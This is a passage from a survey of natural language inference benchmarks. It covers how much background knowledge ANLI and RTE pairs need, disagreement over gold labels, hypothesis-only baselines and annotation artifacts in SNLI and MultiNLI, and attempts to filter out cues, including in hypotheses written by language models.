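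*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022) reports the largest annotation, which applied a scheme of 40 labels to all 3,200 pairs in the development sets of Adversarial NLI (ANLI). One expert spent several hundred hours labeling the pairs, and applied a label only if a person would need that phenomenon to reach the answer. In each of the three rounds, between 58% and 64% of pairs received a "reasoning" label, which covers judgments of plausibility and part-whole relations as well as facts. The narrower "facts" label applied to 19% of pairs in the first round and roughly 25% in the later two.

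A second expert re-annotated 300 of the ANLI pairs. The two experts agreed on 72% of their decisions about whether a broad label applied, and on 91% for the narrower labels. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is 50% only for labels that apply to about half the pairs. Two annotators who each put a label on a random 5% of pairs would agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually leave it off. Several of the narrower ANLI labels are about that rare, so 91% is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

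| Study | Pairs annotated | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoBue and Yates | entailments and contradictions in RTE-5, about 390 | pairs that need more than linguistic knowledge | 108, about 28% |
| Garoufi | 500 from RTE-2 | pairs with a "reasoning" step, in a broad sense | 65.75% |
| Cabrio and Magnini | 243 from RTE-5 | steps that use general background knowledge | 107 of 486, or 22% |
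| Williams and colleagues | 3,200 from ANLI | pairs that need a common fact | 19% to about 25% |

The annotators counted different things, so these percentages do not show that RTE-2 needs more knowledge than ANLI. Even the lower percentages are large enough to affect how we interpret a score. If a quarter of the pairs in a test need an outside fact, a system that reads every sentence perfectly but has none of those facts could score as low as 75%.

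Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, analysed the world knowledge needed to infer the hypothesis in about 20 RTE-5 pairs. He picked interesting cases, so the sample can't show how common such pairs are, but most were actual errors made by his own system. Clark also noted that methods relying on explicit knowledge had not had much success in the RTE contests, although he thought that an intelligent system should eventually be able to use such methods.

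### Using the labels to explain errors

Labels on each pair let a researcher check whether a system does worse on pairs that need background knowledge. Williams and colleagues did this for eight models from 2019 and 2020. The best, ALBERT-XXLarge, gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.61 on pairs with a reasoning label, 0.64 on pairs involving numbers, and 0.63 on "basic" pairs, which involve such things as negation, comparison and "and". Its lowest average, 0.56, was on "tricky" pairs, which rely on wordplay, word order or what a speaker implies. So the pairs that needed reasoning were only slightly harder for this model than most of the others.

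One reason may be that the groups overlap. For example, one ANLI premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The worker who wrote the pair in 2019 labelled it "entailment", because the two films were those ages. The model answered "contradiction". The annotator marked the pair as involving facts, ages, coordination and wordplay, among other things. The model may have lacked information about the year, subtracted wrongly, or treated the title as the name of a single film, which couldn't have two ages. Its error lowers the average for every category the annotator marked, whichever one caused it.

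Newer models score higher on ANLI, but the overall score does not show whether they learned more facts, read more accurately or improved at arithmetic.

Cabrio and Magnini proposed a way to separate the steps in a pair. The annotator rewrites one part of the premise at a time, leaving the rest alone, and asks whether the rewritten sentence still follows. In one of their examples, the premise is that the tiny Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted to prohibit "the phenomenon of naked hiking". The hypothesis is "The Swiss canton of Appenzell has prohibited naked hiking". They split this into four smaller pairs:

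| Change to the premise | Type of step |
|---|---|
| Drop "tiny" | modifier |
| Replace "Appenzell Innerrhoden" with "Appenzell" | coreference |
| Drop "the phenomenon of" | transparent head (a noun that adds little) |
| Replace "voted to prohibit" with "prohibited" | general inference |

Each change preserves the truth of the premise, so the annotators labelled all four pairs "entailment". If a system gets the original pair and one of the four smaller pairs wrong, the change in that smaller pair probably caused the error. If it gets only the original pair wrong, it may be unable to combine the changes.

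The types still don't cleanly separate language from knowledge. Cabrio and Magnini treat "Appenzell Innerrhoden" and "Appenzell" as two names for one thing. But Switzerland has another canton, Appenzell Ausserrhoden, so deciding that the names match requires some knowledge of geography or a close reading of the context. Similarly, a system might reject the last step because it lacks the information that a vote in the canton makes law, or because it interprets "voted to prohibit" too cautiously.

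Splitting pairs also shows why grouping errors by the phenomena present can mislead. One premise mentions "Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon", and the hypothesis calls Calderon the outgoing president. To compare them, a system has to recognize that "Mexico's president" and "president of Mexico" mean the same thing, and that the name and the title refer to one man. Both steps support entailment, and only the opposition between "new" and "outgoing" makes the pair a contradiction.

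Cabrio and Magnini found 18 steps in their sample that depended on synonyms, each of which supported entailment on its own. Yet four occurred in pairs whose overall label was "contradiction" or "unknown". A system that wrongly answers "entailment" on one of those four pairs may have handled the synonym correctly. Cabrio and Magnini suggest that this is partly why developers learned so little in 2009 from removing WordNet and other resources from their systems.

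### Disagreement over the correct label

All of these annotations start from the label in the answer key and work out how a reader could reach it. Some of those labels are themselves doubtful. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, asked 12 graduate students to label 224 pairs from SICK, a dataset of simplified sentences based largely on captions, and to justify each answer. Three students judged each pair in each direction. One premise was "A man is talking on the phone", and the hypothesis was "A man is making a phone call". The three students gave three different answers:

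- Entailment, because talking on the phone implies a phone call.
- Neutral, because the other person may have made the call.
- Contradiction, because making a call comes before talking and rules it out.

All three students understood that a man was on the phone, but they disagreed about whether "making a phone call" means taking part in a call, starting one or dialling. A system could give any of the students' answers for the same reason the student did, but only one would be marked correct.

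The students' answers differed from the original SICK labels in 17% of cases. Kalouli and colleagues assumed that their own annotators were more reliable because they had better training and more time. If so, many of the "errors" recorded on SICK may be correct answers. But some of the students' answers broke their instructions, which were to treat the premise as everything they knew about a scene. For example, one answer labelled a premise about two sumo wrestlers fighting and a hypothesis about a man riding a water toy as a "contradiction", with the explanation that the people and activities were completely different. Under the instructions, this pair should have been neutral.

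Many disputes come from an assumption that the instructions leave open. In one RTE-5 pair that LoBue and Yates discuss, a man named Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis is that Fitzpatrick is accused of robbery. The official label is "contradiction". LoBue and Yates could justify this only by assuming that the text listed every charge, an assumption they call "omniscience". Several other pairs also change their labels with the assumption:

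| Premise and hypothesis | Assumption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick admitted two offences; Fitzpatrick is accused of robbery | The text lists every charge | contradiction |
| | The text may leave some out | neutral |
| A woman is carrying a bag; a woman is not carrying a bag | Both sentences describe the same woman | contradiction |
| | There may be two women | neutral |
| A woman is cutting a tomato; she is slicing it | Everyday usage is close enough | entailment |
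| | She might be cutting it into cubes | neutral |
| *Toolbox Murders* was filmed in 1978 and 2004; it is both 41 and 15 years old | The year is 2019 | entailment |
| | The year is 2026 | contradiction |

In the *Toolbox Murders* pair, the correct label has changed since the worker wrote it. The two films are now about 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows today's date and calculates the ages correctly should disagree with the answer key. Williams and colleagues noticed the problem in a similar pair, about the age of a 2012 television film of *Henry V*, and marked it as ambiguous. Their expert also disagreed outright with the official label on 2% to 3.5% of the pairs in each round.

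Cabrio and Magnini's data gives a rough idea of how much a system's score depends on whether it requires strict entailment or accepts probable inference. They classified each of their 243 pairs by type of argument, and two annotators agreed fairly well on a subset of 90 (kappa 0.75). Of the 117 pairs officially labelled "entailment", only 86 were deductive, which amounts to strict entailment. In 21, the premise made the hypothesis probable, and in the other 10, the hypothesis was a likely explanation of what the premise reported. A system that applied the strict rule would therefore answer "neutral" on 31 of the 117 pairs (26%) and be marked wrong each time.

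A system that accepts likely explanations would also be marked wrong on some pairs, because another 12 required that kind of inference and all had the official label "unknown". The annotators presumably found those explanations less convincing, but the key contains no rule for how convincing an explanation has to be.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that people very often still disagreed about what follows from a sentence even when more people were asked or more of the surrounding text was shown. They concluded that this disagreement cannot simply be dismissed as noise. If people disagreed only because they were careless, more answers should reveal a clear majority, and if they lacked information, more context should help. Neither reliably worked, which suggests that readers have different but stable ideas about what follows from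 a sentence.

The ChaosNLI dataset (Nie et al., 2020) shows these differences by recording 100 people's judgments for each pair. It covers pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) reports that the models of the time did little better than chance where people agreed least, and could not predict how the answers would be distributed. Only the second result is clearly a shortcoming of the models. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "entailment", a system that answers "entailment" is marked wrong although nearly half of the people agree with it. This still happens with larger models, as the debatable MultiNLI "errors" of Llama 3.1 405B showed.

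Nighojkar and colleagues argue that "neutral" is particularly troublesome because it can mean two things. An annotator may choose it because there is no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, which they call a true neutral, or because there are strong reasons for both, which they call a conflicting neutral. One SNLI pair concerns two people embracing. They face in opposite directions if they are hugging face to face, but the same way if one is hugging the other from behind. The original annotators were so divided that the pair has no official label, and researchers leave it out of training data.

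To test whether this distinction is useful, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five models on SNLI and MultiNLI with four labels instead of three. In one version, the fourth label covered every pair on which annotators had disagreed. In another, it covered only neutral pairs with low agreement. The models were consistently worse at telling the labels apart in the first version. This is evidence against grouping all disputed pairs together, but weaker evidence for two kinds of neutral, since the models also did better when the fourth label covered only disputed entailments or only disputed contradictions. Researchers also can't tell from votes why an annotator chose "neutral", so they need written reasons like the ones Kalouli and colleagues collected.

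### Claims mistaken for facts

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (April 2026), De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues found errors that are harder to attribute to the answer key. They asked two language models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, to list what 30 short sentences state or imply. Half of the sentences described social situations, and the rest were shorter and mostly factual. Each model then reviewed its own inferences and discarded those it judged unsupported. Human readers classified the resulting statements as factual, deducible or wrong.

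On the social sentences, readers were much less strict than the models. They rejected 7% of Mistral's statements, while Mistral rejected about 22%. Readers were stricter on the factual sentences, where their rejection rates did not differ significantly from the models'. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the shorter sentences gave readers less to support an inference. They also warn that students judged the social sentences and paid online workers judged the others, which may partly explain the difference. Still, people may have no single level of strictness for a model to match.

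De Santis and colleagues also gave each statement to a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, with the original sentence as the premise. HalluScan uses this kind of model to check claims against a source. For the factual sentences, the DeBERTa model marked about 97% of the statements that people called factual as entailed. But it also marked 64% of the GPT-4o mini statements that people judged wrong as entailed, and 18% of the Mistral ones. These last two percentages come from a small number of statements, so the examples are more informative.

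The entailment checker judged that "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" entails "girl steals", and a language model had also listed the theft as a fact. In another example, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like Kai's outfit, and says that she loves it. The checker assigned a high probability that this entails that Robin loves the outfit. It also treated a man's expectation of cold weather on a trip as evidence that he experienced it.

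The answer about Robin is at least understandable. People often mean what they say, and a rule that allows very probable inferences lets readers assume that they do. Garoufi describes an RTE-2 pair in which the premise reports a source's claim with "say", and the hypothesis follows only if the reader trusts that source. A system that learned from such pairs might reasonably infer that Robin means what she says, although the context gives her a motive to be polite.

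An accusation doesn't prove that the accused person is guilty, and ordinary background knowledge doesn't make guilt very probable, so "entailment" is wrong under both the strict and the looser rule. A program that used this checker could approve a summary that reported an accusation as a theft.

Even in this case, the cause of the error is not clear from the wrong label. The checker may have misinterpreted "accused", or it may have responded to the similarity between "stealing" and "steals", since De Santis and colleagues list sensitivity to shared words as another of its weaknesses. The hypothesis, "girl steals", may also have contributed, because a program assembled it from a three-part statement and it is hardly normal English. A researcher could test these explanations by first rewriting the hypothesis as "The girl stole something" and then changing "accused" to "cleared". If the checker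 still answered "entailment" after both changes, it would probably be matching words rather than interpreting the verb.

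## Experiments that hide the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so it should be impossible to determine from only one of them. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", whose label changes if the swimmers in the premise are two women instead of two boys. A classifier given only hypotheses should therefore do no better than one that always predicts the most common label.

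Tsuchiya and two other teams ran similar experiments at about the same time. They removed the premises from a dataset, trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and compared its accuracy on the test hypotheses with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words, and it scored 63.3% on SNLI, where the baseline is 34.3%.

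*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports slightly better results with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premise, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres that also appear in the training data ("matched"), against a baseline of 35.4%, and 52.3% on the other genres.

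Poliak and colleagues ran the widest test, training a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets:

| Dataset | What the pairs are like | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers from captions | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | written by workers from ten genres | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | properties of the participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
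| SciTail | school science | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | rated for how likely the hypothesis is | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | one word of the premise replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | captions edited by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | four captions as the premise | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The model beat the baseline on six datasets and matched it on the other four. On SPR it also beat the best published system, which used both sentences and scored 80.6%. In proportion to the baseline score, the gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two elicited datasets.

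### How workers' habits become cues

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers who have to write many hypotheses quickly fall into routines. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses for it are:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment).
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral).
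- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

To write an entailment, workers often replace specific words in the premise with more general ones, so "dog" becomes "animal" and "guitar" becomes "instrument". For a neutral hypothesis, they add something plausible that the premise leaves open, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a contradiction, they use "no" or "nobody", or they say the people in the photograph are sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

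Even the length of a hypothesis helps predict its label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while about half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral.

Some of these habits may come from the sample hypotheses in SNLI's instructions, which call dogs "animals", add the purpose "to catch a stick" and describe the pets as "sitting on a couch". *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023) found that 54% of SNLI training hypotheses with "sitting" as the main verb are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses.

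### Measuring how strongly a word predicts a label

Poliak and colleagues measure a cue by the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

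Suppose that a training set has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and that 1,000 of them contain "sleeping". If 850 of those are contradictions, p(contradiction | sleeping) is 0.85. If the word and the label were unrelated, we would expect only a third of the 1,000, or about 333. The ratio of 850 to 333 is 2.55, and its logarithm to base 2 gives a PMI of 1.35. The table adds three more words, again with invented counts, and gives both measures for the label each word favours most (for "man", any label):

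| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest p | PMI | PMI with 100 added to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 900 | 60 | 40 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| sleeping | 50 | 100 | 850 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| man | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| unicycle | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.05 |

PMI is the logarithm of the ratio p(label | word) / p(label), so it ranks words in the same order as p(label | word) when the labels are equally common. Both measures rank "unicycle" first, although it appears in only five hypotheses, which could easily share a label by chance and would hardly affect a classifier's score. Gururangan and colleagues avoid this by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which brings the PMI of "unicycle" close to zero. Poliak and colleagues instead ignore words that occur fewer than five times and list the rest by frequency.

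Cues can also be longer than a word. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) calculated the same conditional probability for short patterns that may contain gaps. In SNLI's training data, 99.7% of hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral, and 85.2% of those containing "video games" are contradictions. People rarely write "tall human" unless they are replacing a word like "man" with a more general one and adding a detail at the same time.

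### Easy and hard items

To see how much these cues might inflate the scores of models that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets in two. They called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right, and hard if it didn't. Tsuchiya divided SNLI in the same way. Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which every strong pattern in an easy hypothesis points to the correct label and every strong pattern in a hard one points to a wrong label. All of these models had been trained on SNLI with both sentences:

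| Study | Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| Tsuchiya | parallel LSTM | 87.8% | 57.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT | 98.2% | 71.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa | 98.9% | 75.8% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. This is probably true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because hard items may be difficult for other reasons. One of Liu and colleagues' hard items has a premise about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis describes "a gentleman with no chest hair", and the official label is "entailment". In the training data, "no" is a cue for contradiction and another phrase, "his way", is a cue for neutral, so a model that relies on these cues will get the item wrong. But a bare-chested man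 can have chest hair, so a model that correctly compares the two sentences should answer "neutral" and would also be marked wrong.

Wrong labels are likely to be more common among the hard items, because a classifier that has learned what usually goes with each label will tend to predict a different label when the given one doesn't fit.

The gap has since narrowed. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, the November 2026 study of current models, uses a similar split of MultiNLI and reports that OLMo 3 32B scores 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones. In 2018, DAM scored 85.3% and 55.8% on MultiNLI.

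Deleting the easy items creates new artifacts, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. If we delete the 850 contradictions containing "sleeping" from the invented data, 100 neutral hypotheses and 50 entailments with the word remain, so "sleeping" now predicts "neutral" with a probability of 0.67. Deletion also removes sound inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". The problem lies in how often words and labels occur together, not in any single item, so Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing the cues across the labels.

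### Wording cues, knowledge and misreading

A hypothesis-only model can also be right by using background knowledge about the world. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from irregularities in how a dataset was written. Their SPR result seems to depend largely on background knowledge. Without the premise, the model correctly labelled the hypothesis "Experts were sentient", which is true, and one saying that a campaign was sentient, which is false. A person could do the same. The model failed when the subject was "Some" or "Each side", where a reader needs the premise to know who or what is meant.

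FN+ is a clearer case of a wording cue, because swapping words often produced ungrammatical hypotheses labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the model correctly labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled "not entailed". The model may have learned to recognise bad grammar, which is unrelated to whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

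The hypothesis-only score doesn't separate these explanations, a weakness it shares with the full NLI score. With current models, knowledge is probably the larger complication. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tests models on BioASQ, a set of yes/no biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets, so the models were probably answering from what they knew about biomedicine. Attestation bias, the tendency to answer "entailed" when the hypothesis is true according to a model's training text, could also make a language model appear to have found a wording cue.

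Cues also affect what a developer can conclude about a model that sees both sentences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model interprets negated hypotheses correctly 60% of the time, and otherwise answers "contradiction" because it has seen the word "not". If 90% of the negated hypotheses in a test are contradictions, the model scores

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%

on them, and its developers may think that it has mastered negation. In a test where only a third are contradictions, the same model scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 73%. Its developers may then look for something in the new sentences that it can't interpret, although it interprets negation equally well in both tests. In the first test the cue hid a failure of interpretation, and in the second its absence looked like a new one.

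### Models that see both sentences

A hypothesis-only model is trained without premises, so it can only learn cues in the hypothesis. A model trained on both sentences can also use the premise. Tsuchiya tested two such models for reliance on the hypothesis cue by replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. One model still got 66.0% of the easy items right, but only 33.7% of the hard ones, which is about chance. The models evidently relied on the hypothesis when the premise was hidden, but they may still have used the premise when it was available.

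In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise puts the girl in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

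They edited 300 SNLI items in this way and another 300 from a related task. All were items that a hypothesis-only model or a model that ignores word order had originally got right. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI, gave the new correct answer on about 73% of the edited SNLI items. It was right on 90% of the items whose label changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and RoBERTa may have treated such details as a sign of "neutral" even after the premise confirmed them.

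Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which describes the evidence better than their title's claim that models "don't" ignore context. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues found that many models do sometimes ignore the premise. They took pairs that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaced the premise with one from another pair. The two sentences should then be unrelated, so the model should change its answer to "neutral".

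Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, where hypotheses alone are much less informative, the figure was at least 97%. GPT-3, which needed no training on the task, changed its answer on 93% of MultiNLI pairs when it had seen no worked examples. With three sets of examples, its accuracy improved, but it changed its answer on only 62% of pairs. It may have picked up the cue from the examples, although Elazar and colleagues also suspect it had memorised parts of the benchmark.

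A model can do almost perfectly on this test without interpreting the swapped premises if it answers "neutral" whenever the two sentences share few words. The test also requires random pairs to be neutral. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because only 70% of the 50 random pairs they sampled were neutral. The figure was this low because captions often mention "a man" or "a woman", and when both sentences in a pair mention one, SNLI's rules treat them as the same person.

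### What a failed baseline leaves open

Researchers often report a low hypothesis-only score as evidence that a dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why it isn't, by building datasets that are trivial to solve but pass the test. In one of them, they put a code letter in front of each sentence. The premise gets A, C or E and the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination gives away the label:

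| | Hypothesis begins with B | Hypothesis begins with D | Hypothesis begins with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise begins with A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise begins with C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise begins with E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs once with each label, so neither letter predicts the label by itself. A model that sees both letters can label every item correctly without reading anything else.

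Feng and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%. When they added a single word, the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one example, the premise is about a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Given only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples were captions in which children smile at cameras. People usually smile for photographs, so a person might make the same guess, although Feng and colleagues call the extra word useless to a human reader. It is therefore hard to say whether the model used a wording cue or knowledge.

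A baseline can also fail because the classifier is too weak or has too little data. SICK has 4,500 training pairs, while SNLI has about 550,000. Tsuchiya's classifier labeled all but eight of SICK's 4,927 test hypotheses "neutral", which suggests that it had learned almost nothing. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Lai and Hockenmaier that negation and the overlap between the two sentences are highly predictive of SICK's labels. In DPR, the hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". Anyone who knows about dogs can judge this without the premise, so the 2018 model's score of 50% shows only that it lacked such knowledge.

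A recent test of a dataset about Southeast Asian culture has a similar problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports that two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models had F1 scores of 77 to 88 when given both sentences but only 21 to 29 when given the hypothesis alone. F1 combines how many items of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The paper compares the low scores with a random baseline of 33.3 and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, the models were prompted and not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn its particular cues. If the scores are averages over three equally common labels, a model that answered "neutral" every time would get about 17. The low scores may only mean that the models answered "neutral" to most hypotheses, which is sensible when there is no premise.

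### Attempts to remove the cues

Changing how the data is collected has helped. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that a simple hypothesis-only classifier scores 54.3% on MultiNLI but only 42% to 43% on ANLI, whose workers had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. Elazar and colleagues found a similar improvement on WANLI, which workers and a language model produced together. Their hypothesis-only models beat the baseline by 7 points on WANLI and by up to 26 on MultiNLI. But data that is hard for one model can still contain cues. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders chose wrong answers that fooled a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that read the full input, then solved it easily.

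Careful instructions to a language model may not be enough to prevent artifacts either. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, asked Gemini-Pro to turn one hypothesis into others with different labels by changing only the necessary words, and then to paraphrase the results. They report that hypothesis-only accuracy was similar to that on other benchmarks and take this as a sign of minimal artifacts, but those benchmarks include SNLI, so the similarity isn't very reassuring. In about half of the dataset, they also left one kind of entailment unparaphrased, and the lack of paraphrasing might itself have become a cue.

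Filtering an existing training set works better than Gururangan and colleagues' warning might suggest, but it is expensive. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training pair that contained a strongly predictive pattern, trained a model called InferSent on what was left, and compared it with the same model trained on a random sample of equal size:

| Training data for InferSent | Share of SNLI kept | All items | Easy | Hard |
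|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Filtered, moderate | 43.8% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 61.5% |
| Random sample of the same size | 43.8% | 82.8% | 96.9% | 56.0% |
| Filtered, strict | 4.0% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |

Moderate filtering raised accuracy on hard items by 2.6 points, or by 5.5 points compared with the random sample. Strict filtering almost closed the gap between easy and hard items, mainly by making the model much worse at the easy ones, so a small gap is a poor measure of success.

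Other repairs keep all the data. Nguyen replaced words in SNLI's hypotheses with similar ones to even out the vocabulary, but hypothesis-only accuracy fell just from 69.4% to 68.2%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives items full of artifacts less weight in training. Turning the method off lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. The ordinary SNLI test contains the same cues as the training data, so this difference doesn't show whether the method makes the model rely less on those cues.

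Elazar and colleagues had the clearest success. They added training pairs with swapped premises, labelled "neutral", so that the same hypothesis appeared with more than one label. T5-large then changed its answer on 99.7% of swapped MultiNLI test pairs, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But they made the new training pairs the same way as the test pairs, so a model could do well on both by learning to recognise unrelated sentences. The result doesn't show that T5 interprets related sentences any better. The approach was less successful with GPT-3. Adding swapped pairs to its worked examples raised the rate at which it changed its answer from 66% to 77%, but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 66%.

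### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models now write much of the data that workers used to, and the same patterns are stronger in what the models write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, following SNLI's instructions. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

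GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for training. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, for example, it wrote a hypothesis about two women swimming in a pool. The models also copied words from the sample hypotheses in the instructions. "Couch" and "sitting" became signs of contradiction in Mistral's data, much as "sitting" had in the human data.

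In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak trained Naive Bayes classifiers on only the ten most informative words of each dataset. The classifiers exceeded 60% accuracy on each LLM's hypotheses but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The cues in SNLI's human-written hypotheses are spread over many more words, presumably because thousands of people wrote those hypotheses.

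Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. Someone checking GPT-4's pairs one at a time would have found little wrong with them, even though a classifier could label 96% of them correctly without seeing the premise.

### Cues and current models

These models are now old, and people usually prompt current ones without training them on an NLI dataset. A prompted model has less opportunity to learn a particular dataset's cues, though its training text may have included the dataset. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tests eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting classes of words from both sentences and measuring how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remains. For example, if guessing gives 33%, a model that falls from 83% to 58% has kept half of its above-chance accuracy.

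With all nouns deleted, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the difference. The public training data for the OLMo models contained premises from 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but from 21% of the items in MultiNLI.

Text without nouns is very unnatural, and Elazar and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour on damaged input may not show how it treats ordinary input. Comparing two sets of new items partly addresses this objection, because both sets are damaged in the same way. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for these items, based on Wikipedia sentences published after 1 September 2026. They wrote one set in MultiNLI's style and the other under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers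 then checked the labels.

| Words left in the text | Accuracy kept, MultiNLI style | Accuracy kept, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When only the nouns were removed, all models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. The reverse was true for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, a condition that removes "not", "no" and the other small words that carry many of the cues. Current models can evidently use these cues when they have little else.

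The models need the usual cues much less when they see the complete items. On complete items without those cues, the eight models scored 93% to 98%, and each did only 1 to 5 points better on the MultiNLI-style items. Some of that difference may be due to length, since the hypotheses without cues were also longer.

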